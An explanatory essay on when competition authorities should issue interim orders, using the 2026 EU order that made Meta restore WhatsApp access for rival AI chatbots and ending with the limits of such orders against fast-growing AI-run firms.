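Authorities can issue interim orders quickly because they don't have to prove their case first, so some orders will restrain firms that did nothing wrong. *Act First, Learn Later*, a June 2026 post on ICLE's blog Truth on the Market, argues that such measures "front-load the costs of being wrong". It objects that authorities on four continents had moved to reshape AI products within about a week, mostly before any final decision had found the conduct harmful.

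A simple calculation shows when that risk is worth taking. Let *p* be the chance that the conduct is unlawful and harmful, *H* the harm it would do before a final decision, and *C* the cost of an order if the conduct turns out to be lawful. On average, an order does more good than harm if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

If the harm would be four times the cost of a mistaken order, an authority should act when it is more than 20% sure, but that threshold rises to 80% if the cost would be four times the harm. The requirement of irreparable harm fits this reasoning, because *H* is larger when the harm can't be undone.

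Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, argued that *H* was large and *C* small. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026), she warned that without the order, the market could tip before the investigation ended, and the harm "could be almost impossible to repair". She said that competition authorities had sometimes acted too slowly, leaving dominant firms too entrenched to challenge. Meta only had to go back to what it had chosen to do until January, without building anything new.

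Meta disputes that the order costs little. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies could now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. This complaint grew stronger on 1 October 2026, when Meta resumed charging other businesses for the same kind of message. AI developers in the EU still pay nothing, because the order holds Meta to its terms from before October 2025.

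Interim orders may also discourage companies from opening their platforms to others. Steptoe explains that the Commission can more easily challenge a company for withdrawing access than for never giving it. A 2025 EU ruling about Google's Android Auto reduces this problem somewhat, because it held that refusing access to a digital platform can be unlawful even when rivals could manage without it. But the ruling did not cover platforms that a company had built only for its own use, so the Commission would find it harder to challenge an AI-run enterprise that kept all its systems closed from the beginning.

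The Commission still had the better argument in this case. The assistants' messages made up less than 1% of WhatsApp's traffic, and a court can end the order at any time. Meta would lose some fees and some of Meta AI's lead if the order proved mistaken, whereas several start-ups could disappear if the Commission wrongly did nothing. The same reasoning would not support an order to shut down a profitable service or sell a division, which would be much harder to reverse.

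Fast growth makes ICLE's objection more serious in another way. If a market settles within a year and the final decision takes six years, the interim order will probably have more effect than the final one. Officials would then be making the more important decision with less evidence. The EU order can last three years, during which a firm in the fast scenario would double nine times. Regular reviews of such orders would help, as would compensation for firms that officials restrained by mistake. US courts already require private companies seeking an injunction to put up money for such compensation, but they exempt the federal government.

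### Growth without a suspected violation

A regulator can issue an interim order only as part of a case, because the order's purpose is to protect the case's result. The Commission could act against Meta because it suspected that Meta was a dominant firm unlawfully shutting out rivals. It could not have ordered Meta to stop improving Meta AI, advertising it or buying more computers to run it. Six days before the order, Meta announced an AI agent that would handle customer service for businesses on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and the order left Meta free to expand that product.

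Other laws can support a broader interim order, as privacy law did when Italy stopped ChatGPT in 2023. But that order also depended on a suspected violation, and OpenAI could end it by complying. An AI-run enterprise could double every four months while following every privacy and competition rule.

An AI-run firm might take over its market just by charging less. Its rivals might lose even with full access to WhatsApp and every other platform, and no authority would have grounds for an interim order at any point.
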